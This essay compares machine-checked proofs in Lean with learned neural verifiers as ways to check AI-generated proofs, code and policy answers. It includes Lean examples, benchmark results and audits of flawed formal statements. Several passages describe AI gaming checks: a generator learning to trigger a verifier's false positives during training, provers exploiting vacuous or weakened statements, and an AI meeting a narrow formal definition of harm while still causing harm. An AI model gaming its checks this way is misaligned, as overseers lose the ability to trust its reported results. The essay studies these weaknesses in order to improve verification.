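# Checking AI outputs with machine-checked proofs or with learned verifiers

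## Two ways to check what an AI produces

AI systems now produce proofs, programs and arguments faster than people can read them, but there are two ways to check this work automatically. The first uses a proof assistant, which is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. The AI supplies a formal proof of its claim, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof by applying fixed rules of logic. The second uses a learned verifier, a neural network that estimates whether the AI's output is correct. Either can stand in for a human reader, but the kernel's acceptance means that the proof follows the rules of logic, while the verifier's acceptance is an estimate that could be wrong.

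In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the project generated 13 million lines in 11 days, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A person reading one line per second would need five months without sleep, but a kernel can check the lines instead. Most of what AI produces has no such checker. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed AI systems that do scientific research and found that 83% of the 24 runnable systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. They treat theorem proving as the purest case of work that comes with its own checker. They also ask what could do the checking in other fields, and a learned verifier is one candidate.

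### Soundness and completeness

The terms used to judge a checker come largely from the theory of interactive proofs. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts how Goldwasser and colleagues set out that theory in 1989 as an exchange in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions the prover before deciding whether to accept it. For AI, the prover is the generator, the model whose outputs are being checked.

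A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, whatever anyone submits in support of it. It is complete if every true claim of the kind it checks has some proof or output that it accepts. Neither property is much use alone, because a program can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

Some checkers use randomness, and for these the definitions allow a small error. Write Acc(P, x; r) = 1 when the checker, having drawn the random numbers r, accepts claim x from a prover with strategy P. A soundness error of at most ε then means that for every false claim x and every strategy P,

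$$\Pr_r[\mathrm{Acc}(P,x;r)=1] \le \varepsilon.$$

The completeness error is the chance that the checker rejects an honest proof of a true claim. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) proves soundness errors below 2⁻²³, about one in eight million, for six families of tasks. These bounds hold for every strategy, including forms of cheating that nobody has thought of yet, because the probability is over the checker's own random draws.

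A kernel uses no randomness, and its designers aim for a soundness error of zero. They promise much less about completeness, because a true statement may have no proof in the system, or have one that nobody finds. When the kernel rejects a proof, it therefore shows only that this proof failed.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Someone first writes the claim as a formal statement in the proof assistant's language. A mathematician, an AI or a program that tries thousands of combinations can then search for a proof. A successful search produces a proof term, an expression in which every step applies a rule, an axiom or an earlier theorem. The kernel checks that each step is valid.

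In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes on the Lean proof assistant, Freer and Subramanian (2026) compare the proof term to a certificate in cryptography, which lets a simple checker confirm a claim without trusting whoever produced it. The search for a proof can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, since a bad search yields either no term or a term that the kernel rejects.

The tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, from the makers of Lean, has an example small enough to follow in full. The claim is that the sum of two even numbers is even. With most of the names changed, the code reads:

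```lean
def IsEven (x : Nat) := ∃ k, x = 2 * k

theorem sum_is_even {a b : Nat} (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) :=
  match ha, hb with
  | ⟨m, hm⟩, ⟨n, hn⟩ =>
    ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines x as even if x = 2 × k for some natural number k. The formal statement runs from the word `theorem` to the next `:=`. It means that for any natural numbers a and b, given evidence ha that a is even and evidence hb that b is even, a + b is even.

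Everything after that is the proof. It unpacks ha into a number m and the fact that a = 2 × m, and unpacks hb into a number n and the fact that b = 2 × n. The next step requires a number whose double is a + b, and the proof uses m + n. The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", then proves the equation by replacing a with 2 × m and b with 2 × n and applying `Nat.mul_add`, the library's distributive law, which makes the two sides identical.

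Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a term, or value, of that type. The kernel rejects a term whose type is not the statement, much as a compiler rejects text where a program calls for a number. Here the term is a pair: the number m + n and the evidence that its double is a + b. The `rw` command is a tactic, a program that writes part of the term. Nobody needs to trust it because, as the 2026 course page *Introduction to Lean* explains, proofs written with tactics or by hand all end as one term that the kernel checks.

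Suppose an AI offered m × n instead. If a and b are both 2, then m and n are both 1, and doubling m × n gives 2 rather than 4. The required equation fails in this case, so it has no valid general proof, and Lean rejects any attempt at one.

The kernel would not catch every mistake. If the definition had a 1 in place of the 2, every number would count as even, and the same proof would still compile. The kernel would be correct to accept it, because the theorem as written would be true, but the theorem would no longer be about even numbers.

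### A learned verifier on the same claim

A learned verifier doesn't need a formal language. It could take the claim together with an argument in ordinary English, such as "Let a be twice m and b be twice n. Then a + b is twice m + n, so it is even," and return a score, say 0.97. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) writes the verifier as a function v(x, z) that takes a problem x and a proposed solution z and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the solution is correct. Whoever runs the verifier picks a threshold, perhaps 0.9, and accepts solutions that score above it.

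The verifier learns to score arguments from examples. In the simplest arrangement, people grade thousands of arguments as right or wrong, and training adjusts the network until its scores agree with their grades. Nobody writes down what makes an argument valid. A worse argument for the same claim is that 2 + 4 is 6 and 10 + 12 is 22, so two even numbers always have an even sum. The sums are correct and the conclusion is true, but two examples do not prove a general rule. A verifier would probably score this argument low if its graders had marked down many like it, but might well score it high if the labels had recorded only whether the conclusion was true.

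*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) gives the usual two measures of error. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If a verifier accepts 10 of the 200 wrong arguments in a test set and rejects 40 of the 800 correct ones, both rates are 5%.

How much a false positive matters depends on how the verifier is used. A developer can use it to filter finished outputs, discarding those below the threshold or keeping the best of several. A false positive then lets through one bad output. The developer can also use the verifier's scores as rewards in training, which makes high-scoring kinds of output more common. A false positive can then teach the generator to produce more bad outputs of the same kind. Ray points out that the generator can learn this from repeated rewards,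 without access to the verifier's code.

An exploitable false positive is a wrongful acceptance that a generator can learn to trigger. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) ties exploitability to whether the generator being trained can produce the trigger, the feature of an output that causes the error. A flaw does no harm if the generator never produces its trigger, but if it does so even occasionally, training rewards those outputs and makes them more common.

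### What an acceptance is worth

A kernel's guarantee covers every input, including one that an adversary designed to get past it. But the guarantee applies only to the formal statement, and it holds only if the trusted base (the kernel, compiler, hardware, axioms and definitions) works. Lean's manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. Lean's main kernel has about 8,000 lines, by Freer and Subramanian's count, which is small enough for experts to study, but it can still have bugs. A July 2026 release of Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement, including a contradiction.

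A learned verifier's error rate comes from comparing its verdicts with the truth on a sample of outputs. The rate applies to that sample and, within the usual statistical margin, to further outputs from the same source. Only further testing can show whether it holds for a different kind of output, and a generator's outputs keep changing during training. This limit applies even to a measured rate of zero. Ray's stricter verifiers accepted none of the wrong outputs in his main tests, but he notes that this result holds for the cases he generated, not for every possible output.

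*Trust but Verify* (2026) used language models as verifiers to accept or reject other models' answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines, accepted answers were barely more accurate than rejected ones. The paper attributes this to the verifiers lacking the knowledge the questions required.

We can also require soundness of a neural network, meaning that no output, however contrived, gets a wrong answer accepted. Some researchers train towards this with prover–verifier games, in which the generator learns to convince a verifier that is itself still learning. But a network that has resisted every attack in training has been tested only against those attacks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sorts earlier work by whether a method bounds false acceptance for every prover or reports an average over a distribution of tasks. It also describes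 the Self-Proving Models of Amit and colleagues, which combine the two. Their fixed, hand-written verifier is sound against every prover, and only the model's success at convincing it is an average. Similarly, when an AI writes Lean proofs, how often it finds one varies with the model and the problem, but the soundness of the kernel does not depend on the model.

A learned verifier, however, can score a wider range of outputs, including business plans and historical arguments, for which nobody has a formal statement to give a proof kernel.

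### Where the two methods came from

The proof-assistant approach began partly as a way to save memory. In 1972 the computer scientist Robin Milner built a proof checker called Stanford LCF, but its stored proofs kept filling the memory of a machine that could address little more than a megabyte. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, which *50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025) dates to 1975, Milner decided to store theorems without the steps that proved them. To prevent fake theorems, he made "theorem" a protected data type in the programming language ML. A program could create a value of that type only by applying the rules of inference to axioms or existing theorems, and ML's type checker enforced this restriction.

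A different design is named after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, explains that a system meets the de Bruijn criterion if it stores the full low-level proof, so that a small independent program can check it. Someone who distrusts the original system entirely can write that program. An LCF-style system doesn't provide this stored proof, so a sceptic has to trust its kernel. Isabelle descends from LCF, while Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean produce proof terms that others can recheck. Both designs still require some trust. The course page *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes the aim as concentrating that trust in code and rules small enough to inspect.

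Necula and Lee (1996) applied the same idea to ordinary software in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. They wrote network packet filters in machine-level code and attached to each a formal proof that it was safe to run inside an operating system, a method they called proof-carrying code. Each proof needed checking only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those produced with other safety techniques.

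Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes a procedure close to what people now propose for AI. The recipient of the code publishes a safety policy. Both sides then compute a logical formula, the verification condition, from the code and the policy. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. The untrusted producer does the hard part, which is proving the formula, and the recipient checks the proof with a simple validator. The recipient has to trust only that validator and the soundness of the policy. If someone tampers with the code and its proof and the pair still passes, the altered code is also safe. One of Necula's examples is a function that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires it only to read permitted memory and return an integer, so a function that ignored the list and always returned zero would also satisfy the policy.

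Learned verifiers for mathematical reasoning have a shorter history. An early landmark is OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021), which used 8,500 school arithmetic problems and models from the now-obsolete GPT-3 family. The researchers trained a generator briefly, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled a solution correct if its final answer was correct. No human graded the reasoning, so solutions with faulty reasoning but the right answer also counted as correct. A second network learned from these labels to predict the probability that a solution was correct. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system returned the one that the second network scored highest.

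This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. A small verifier also worked well with a large generator, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics instead of following the reasoning. When they gave the smaller of their two verifiers more solutions to choose from, results improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall, apparently because searching that many turns up wrong solutions that fool the verifier.

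## Deciding which outputs can be stated formally

A kernel can check only what someone has written in its language, so the first step in checking an AI's output is to decide whether its claim can be stated formally and how much work that would take. Mathematical claims nearly always can be, and the work required has fallen a lot since 2025. Specifications can capture most of what a program should do, though the people and AI systems that write them tend to leave things out. Company policies and laws can be only partly translated into logic. Forecasts, advice and moral judgments mostly can't be, although some part of them often can.

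### Mathematics

Until recently, people turned published proofs into formal ones by hand. One of the largest such projects formalized the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Hales, who led the project, estimates that it took about 20 work-years and produced 500,000 lines. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem has 26 times as many lines and took 11 days. Line counts are a poor basis for comparison because machine-written proofs run long. In March 2026, the company Math Inc. used AI to formalize a theorem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, and pruning later cut the proof from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. Even allowing for this, Anthropic's formalization took far less human labour than the Kepler project.

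AI formalization of mathematics improved quickly. In September 2025, Math Inc.'s system still needed people to step in whenever it got stuck on the prime number theorem. By May 2026, a group at Meta had formalized a large part of 26 textbooks.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running a general-purpose Claude model produced the September 2026 proof, generating about six billion tokens (word fragments) of output. Their first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent could pick an unproved statement, prove it by assuming the statements it depended on, and leave those for other agents to prove. The finished proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

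People contributed almost nothing to the mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, they wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and reviewed one another's work. Several of these statements were false as first written. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another caught the error by computing a case that the first had argued for without computing. Such mistakes can waste time but cannot invalidate the result, because the kernel won't accept a proof of a false lemma. An intermediate definition that differed from the textbook's would not undermine the final theorem either, because its statement uses only positive whole numbers, addition and powers. A comparison program confirmed that this statement matches the one in Mathlib,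 the main library of formal mathematics for Lean.

Fermat's Last Theorem was already known to be true, since Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize the theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. But it does show how much time and money checking now takes. In 1993, reviewers took two months to find the gap in Wiles's first attempt at a proof. Smaller projects also no longer need a laboratory's budget. Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which concerns writing odd numbers as sums of three primes, in three days.

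Formal proofs have become much easier to find, at least where a written proof already exists. Missing definitions are now the more likely obstacle. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines, but Anthropic describes the mathematics formalized so far as a "tiny fraction" of the whole. If a theorem's statement uses a concept that the library lacks, someone must define it first, and the kernel cannot check whether the definition is the usual one. This matters for the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement has to list whole families of groups. AI can write definitions too, and the Fermat agents wrote many. But anyone relying on a theorem has to trust every definition in its statement, and the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem has almost none to check.

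The Fermat proof also hasn't filled the gaps in the shared library. Buzzard considers such AI-written proofs robust enough to build on, but Anthropic notes that this one is not yet in a form that would be accepted into Mathlib.

### Programs

A program's specification usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes the right output for each of them. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that receives a sorted list and a number k. It must return the first position of k, counting from zero, or −1 if k is absent. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20, the right answer is 1.

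Each part can be too strict or too loose. A precondition that required strictly increasing numbers would exclude this list, and one that checked only the list's length would let in unsorted lists. A postcondition that did not allow −1 would reject correct programs. One that required only that k be at the returned position would accept the answer 3, which is a position of 20 but not the first.

Once the specification exists, a proof has to connect it to the code. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) show each step for a small Rust program that reverses the digits of a 32-bit integer and returns 0 if the result is too large for 32 bits. The specification defines the right answer with a recursive function over numbers of any size. Software translates the program into Lean, where every arithmetic operation either returns a number or fails,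 so the proof must address overflow explicitly. The resulting theorem is that for every 32-bit input, the program finishes without failing and returns the specified answer.

The hard part of the proof is the loop, which needs an invariant, a fact that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. This program keeps the remaining digits in a variable `cur` and the digits reversed so far in `res`. For the input 123, the pair runs (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32), (0, 321). The invariant is that moving the remaining digits one at a time from the end of `cur` to the end of `res` would give 321. When `cur` reaches 0, no digits are left to move, so `res` is the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 found the invariant without help and wrote the proof, about 150 lines, in about two minutes.

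Work like this used to take a great deal of human labor. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, recall that two landmarks of the field, the operating-system core seL4 and the C compiler CompCert, each took many person-years. In their own project on cryptographic code, reported in May 2026, people still had to find the loop invariants and design the specifications. By October, the agents that Serbanuta and colleagues used were finding invariants themselves. The agents proved all 1,325 theorems from VeriContest, a benchmark of 1,007 competition problems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. Competition programs are short, and production cryptography may be harder, but finding invariants no longer looks like a task that only people can do.

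Other benchmarks show the same thing. *P³* (2026) sorts them by how much the model has to write. For VERINA and CLEVER, it writes the specification, the code and the proof. AlgoVeri and Vericoding supply the specification, and the model writes the code and the proof. Vericoding has more than 12,000 specifications. The table covers only proving. It draws on *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, for which Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) built EasyProver around an off-the-shelf Claude model. NTP4VC is a collection of proof tasks from industrial software.

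| Benchmark | Tasks | Best general-purpose model in earlier tests | EasyProver, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | 19.6% | 100% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 18.2% | 100% |
| NTP4VC | 600 | 1.7% | 99.5% |
| CLEVER | 161 | 23.6% | 79.0% of the 143 tasks that work in its version of Lean |

The figures in the last column are slightly high because they also count refutations, where the system proves that the benchmark's statement is false. Because scores on these tests were already near the maximum, Ganguly and colleagues built a harder test from Rust programs, where machine arithmetic and changing data complicate the proofs. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, with half an hour for each.

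Writing the specification is a separate skill. When VeriContest appeared in May 2026, the strongest model tested, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code on the first attempt for 92% of problems but a correct specification for only 48%. It produced an accepted proof for 14%, and did all three from the problem description for 5%. Serbanuta and colleagues have since raised the proof figure to 100%, using a different proof assistant and allowing repeated attempts, but they took the benchmark's specifications as given.

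Models seem to write better specifications for smaller tasks. On CLEVER, which asks for short, self-contained functions, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 could write a defensible specification for 98.8% of the problems over several runs, though that figure rests largely on the model's own judgment, which the researchers inspected. On the 581 competition problems that Agarwal and colleagues used, the best model managed 77.8% and other leading models between 51% and 58%. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports 56% for real software. These studies used different models and grading, and newer models have come out since, so the figures give only a rough order.

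Benchmarks show how easily people get specifications wrong. CLEVER scores a model's specification by requiring a proof that it is equivalent to a reference written by a person. Sosso and colleagues found apparent errors in 80 of the 161 references, and the benchmark's authors accepted every finding. Two tasks depended on unsolved problems in mathematics. In the original evaluation, models completed only 1 of the 161 tasks end to end. In the audit, the best system reached 96.2% with its own specifications on the tasks without such defects in their fixed parts. Lenient tests can instead inflate scores by missing errors. In *VeriScale* (2026), stricter tests on VERINA lowered scores by about 11% for code and about 24% for specifications.

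The work of Ma and colleagues is the closest of these to everyday programming. They took 500 real issues from open-source Python projects and built a formal specification for each, starting from the known fix. For an issue about a histogram with part of the plot cut off, the specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and to touch a point on each side. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85% of the issues unaided, judging by the projects' tests, and about 95% when it had a correct specification to verify its code against. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than with none. The most common fault in its specifications was that they correctly described some of the functions involved in the issue but omitted others.

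Some programming work can't be specified this way. Ma and colleagues tried their method on 266 larger tasks and succeeded on 242. In 22 of the other 24, the change had no effect that a precondition or postcondition could describe. Most of these changes only renamed or moved code.

An incomplete specification can still help find bugs. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated system that reads a codebase, decides what to specify and tries to prove it, with almost no human labour. Across three real codebases, it produced over 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. But the autopilot's users can't tell from a list of theorems alone whether it covers what matters to them.

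### A verified program with two bugs

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a programmer's attempt in April 2026 to break a program verified in Lean. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified, and gave the rest to a Claude agent. The agent mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for crashes. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against older compression software.

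In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory corruption in the library's own Lean code, but it found two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover. The more serious was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on while they run. To allocate an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes could list the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Adding 24 made the total wrap around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes, and the program could then write far past the end of them. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

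The second bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. This code used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of billions of gigabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Ordinary unzip software first compares the stated size with the actual size of the file.

Neither bug contradicts a theorem. The runtime is part of the trusted base, which the proofs assume works, and nobody had proved anything about the archive reader. The theorem about compressing and decompressing applies only to files that lean-zip compressed, but an attacker can write any file. A pair of functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so other theorems have to establish that the library implements the compression format.

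This is still a good result for verification, since 105 million runs found no memory corruption in the library's own code. But the theorems are only part of the reason. The Claude agent, which didn't know about the proofs, attributed the absence of memory errors to Lean's type system, which rules out many such errors even in unverified code.

### Written rules

An airline's refund policy is less exact than a program, but it is meant to decide individual cases. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that translates this kind of policy into logic and tests a chatbot's answers against it.

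The walk-through on the AWS news blog uses an airline that accepts corrections to the spelling of a passenger's name only by email and only within 24 hours of purchase. The service breaks the document into small units, translates them into formal logic, and combines them into a set of rules and variables that the customer can inspect and edit. Simplified, the rule might read:

$$\text{correction allowed} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{sent by email} \,\wedge\, \text{hours since purchase} \le 24$$

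Suppose a passenger bought her ticket three days ago, and the chatbot drafts an answer saying she can still correct her name by email. A language model turns this exchange into values for the variables: the correction is allowed, she sends it by email, and 72 hours have passed. A solver, a program that tests whether logical formulas can all be true together, finds that these values contradict the rule. The chatbot can then revise its answer before the passenger sees it.

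The solver's part is reliable, but the translation may not be. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes "less than" where the text means "greater than". Both versions are logically consistent, so the solver returns the same verdict for each, and the error can't be detected from the verdict. If the airline's rule were mistranslated as "at least 24 hours", the solver's reasoning would be valid but would apply to the wrong policy.

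AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), which announced the service's general release, reports up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses. The figure is AWS's own, and "up to" leaves open how often the service does worse. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) says that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

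Outside research is more relevant to that dependence than to the product itself. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) presents a system that translates English requirements into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The paper first discarded 48% of the data in the standard test collections as ambiguous or inconsistent. The system then scored 96% and 100% on the two most strictly cleaned collections, so it translates well when the English has one clear meaning. It had more difficulty with driving law, mainly because the formal vocabulary lacked terms for things the law mentions.

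Ambiguity can at least be detected. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that translates the same medical-device requirement several times and uses a solver to compare the translations. If they disagree, the requirement probably has more than one reading, and a person can decide which one the manufacturer intended.

A policy about actions is easier to enforce than one about prose, because an AI agent's tool call already consists of a named function and its arguments, so checking it requires much less interpretation of language. *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks each tool call an agent proposes, such as a payment or a change to a database, against a formal policy and the record of the agent's earlier actions. This guarantees only that the call complies with the policy, assuming the inputs the system trusts are correct.

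For other policies, the hard part is deciding whether the terms in the rules apply. *PL-Guard* (2026) turns a chatbot's safety policy into logical rules that rely on facts such as "the user request is harmful". A rule can correctly derive a violation from "the request is harmful" and "the model did not refuse", but it cannot establish that the request was harmful, which is what people argue about.

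### Facts, forecasts, advice and judgments

An empirical claim can be easy to state formally and still have no proof. "This drug lowers blood pressure by five points on average" can be written as a statement about measurements, but the axioms of mathematics don't determine what the measurements were. Someone has to enter them as assumptions, and the conclusion is only as reliable as those assumptions. A kernel can check whether the conclusion follows from the data, for example whether the average and its margin of error are calculated correctly from the recorded numbers, but it can't detect invented data.

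Forecasts have the same problem, except that the facts don't exist yet. According to HKU SPACE's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025), an article on AWS's service, automated reasoning cannot predict future events or handle ambiguous situations, and it doesn't suit decisions that need human judgment. A kernel can check some of a forecast's logic, such as whether its probabilities are consistent, but consistent probabilities can still be far from the truth. If a forecaster gives a bill a 40% chance of passing by the end of June and a 30% chance of passing by the end of December, at least one of the numbers must be wrong, because a bill that passes by June has also passed by December.

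Advice depends on what the person wants. Whether someone should take a job abroad, for example, depends on how she weighs the pay against the distance from her family, and she may not have decided that herself. Once she has put numbers on her preferences and the likely outcomes, arithmetic shows which option scores highest, but choosing the numbers is the hard part. Firm constraints are easier to state formally, and a program can prove that a proposed budget stays under its limit or that a timetable has no clashes.

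A good summary contains only claims that its source supports and leaves out nothing important. "Important" has no agreed definition, and testing for support requires a formal version of what the source means. A simple program can confirm that every name and figure in the summary also occurs in the source, but a summary that passes could still attribute one company's figure to another.

Honesty and harm are hard to define formally. A false statement is not a lie if the speaker believes it, so a formal definition of honesty would have to refer to what an AI model believes, and there is no agreed way to establish that. Harm depends on who is asking and what happens afterwards. The same lock-picking instructions can help a tenant who has lost her key or a burglar. People can formalize narrower rules, for example that an agent must never send a customer's card number to an outside address. A proof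 about such a rule is exact, but it covers only the harms that somebody thought to list.

People can sometimes prove an answer wrong even when nobody can prove it right. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) look for errors that a small piece of evidence can prove, such as a counterexample or an internal contradiction, so that a person need not judge the whole answer. For example, a report contradicts itself if it gives two different totals for the same budget. They accept that subjective evaluation often offers no such evidence, and that an answer that survives every challenge may still be wrong.

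### How far formalization can reach

More kinds of output will probably become checkable. Hales mentions a project, launched in September 2026, that aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code. People can also define the missing terms that held back the work on driving law, such as "overtaking". And as the price of formal translation falls, it becomes worthwhile for contracts, tax rules and safety procedures that nobody would have hired a logician to translate.

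But making proofs easier to produce doesn't help when it's unclear what a requirement means. Ma and colleagues argue that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches an intention stated in ordinary language, and Marro and colleagues point out that people who use formal tools still have to make sure the inputs are well specified. A better translator would not have helped with the ambiguous requirements that the *NeuroSTAR* team threw out, because they had no single correct translation.

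This objection seems right about harm and advice but too pessimistic about rules. An airline that finds two readings of its refund policy can choose one and publish it as the policy. Nobody has the authority to settle the meaning of "harmful" in this way. A definition precise enough for a kernel would leave out cases that most people call harmful, so an AI could satisfy the definition and still cause those harms.

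## Checking that the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel can check a proof of a formal statement, but it cannot tell whether the statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician with the grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, gives a short example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. With the names changed, it reads:

```lean
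def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero. If the theorem is written in Lean as "for all natural numbers x, y, z and n, if n is at least 3, then xⁿ + yⁿ ≠ zⁿ", Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This version has no proof, so nobody will be misled by one. Mistakes that leave a statement true are more dangerous, because a proof of the wrong theorem still compiles.

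Subtraction can also cause errors, because Lean gives 0, without any warning, when a larger natural number is taken from a smaller one. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found a problem about two sets whose formal statement is wrong because of this rule. The set M contains every number of the form a² + 1, and N contains every number of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. In ordinary arithmetic, M is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. The second formula gives 2, 1, 2, 5, 10 for b = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so N contains everything in M and also 1.

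The formal statement was that M is a proper subset of N, which is true in ordinary arithmetic. The translation copied the formula symbol for symbol, but in Lean b² − 4b comes to 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3, so the formula gives 5 each time. N therefore loses the numbers 1 and 2 and becomes a proper subset of M, which makes the formal statement false.

Lean's library has other conventions of this sort, because a function in Lean has to return some value for every input. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the square root of a negative number.

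### How translations go wrong

The two-set problem comes from an audit of five collections of formal problems used to test AI provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues sorted the faults by kind, and some kinds do more harm than others.

Some translations leave out one of the theorem's assumptions. In one competition problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version didn't require the points to be different. That made the statement false, because if all 997 points are in the same place, there is only one red point.

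Other formal statements have hypotheses that contradict each other or that nothing can satisfy. Such a theorem is vacuously true, meaning it holds for every object that meets the hypotheses because no object does. One problem concerned an infinite word, such as abababab…, whose shortest repeating block has length N. The Lean version required that no number smaller than N be a period of the word. But zero is smaller than N, and shifting a word by zero places never changes it, so zero always counts as a period. No word could meet the condition, and a prover could "solve" the problem in a few lines without any of the intended mathematics.

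Leaving out the word "positive" made the theorem in the Fermat example false, but the same slip can also make a theorem vacuous. Another problem assumes that for every positive n, certain values attached to the divisors of n add up to 2ⁿ. The translator left "positive" out of this hypothesis, so it must also hold for n = 0. Lean's library gives zero an empty set of divisors, so for n = 0 the hypothesis becomes 0 = 1 and can never hold.

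A weakened conclusion is harder to notice. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad requires a proof of an inequality about the side lengths of a triangle and a description of when equality holds. Several Lean versions contain only the inequality, so a correct proof of one of them leaves the second part unsolved. Similarly, an AI system called Aristotle proved a weaker version of Problem 124 on a list of open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody noticed that it was weaker than Erdős intended until the proof turned out to be trivial.

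The last main kind of error is a wrong definition, and ordinary notation makes this error easy to make. The course slides *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) list six formal readings of a single integral sign, which usually agree but not always. For example, integrating the constant 1 from 1 down to 0 gives −1 under the reading that keeps track of direction, but 0 under the reading that integrates over the set of numbers greater than 1 and at most 0, which is empty. A mathematician picks the right reading from context, usually without noticing the choice.

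To search for faults at scale, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for risky patterns. For example, when one finds a subtraction of natural numbers, it tries to prove that the result can't go below zero, and reports a finding if it can't. Across 13 released versions of the five collections, containing about 10,000 problems, the programs produced 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, including 1,518 about possible division by zero and 796 about subtraction, but 398 findings came with a machine-checkable certificate of a real defect, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses can't all be true.

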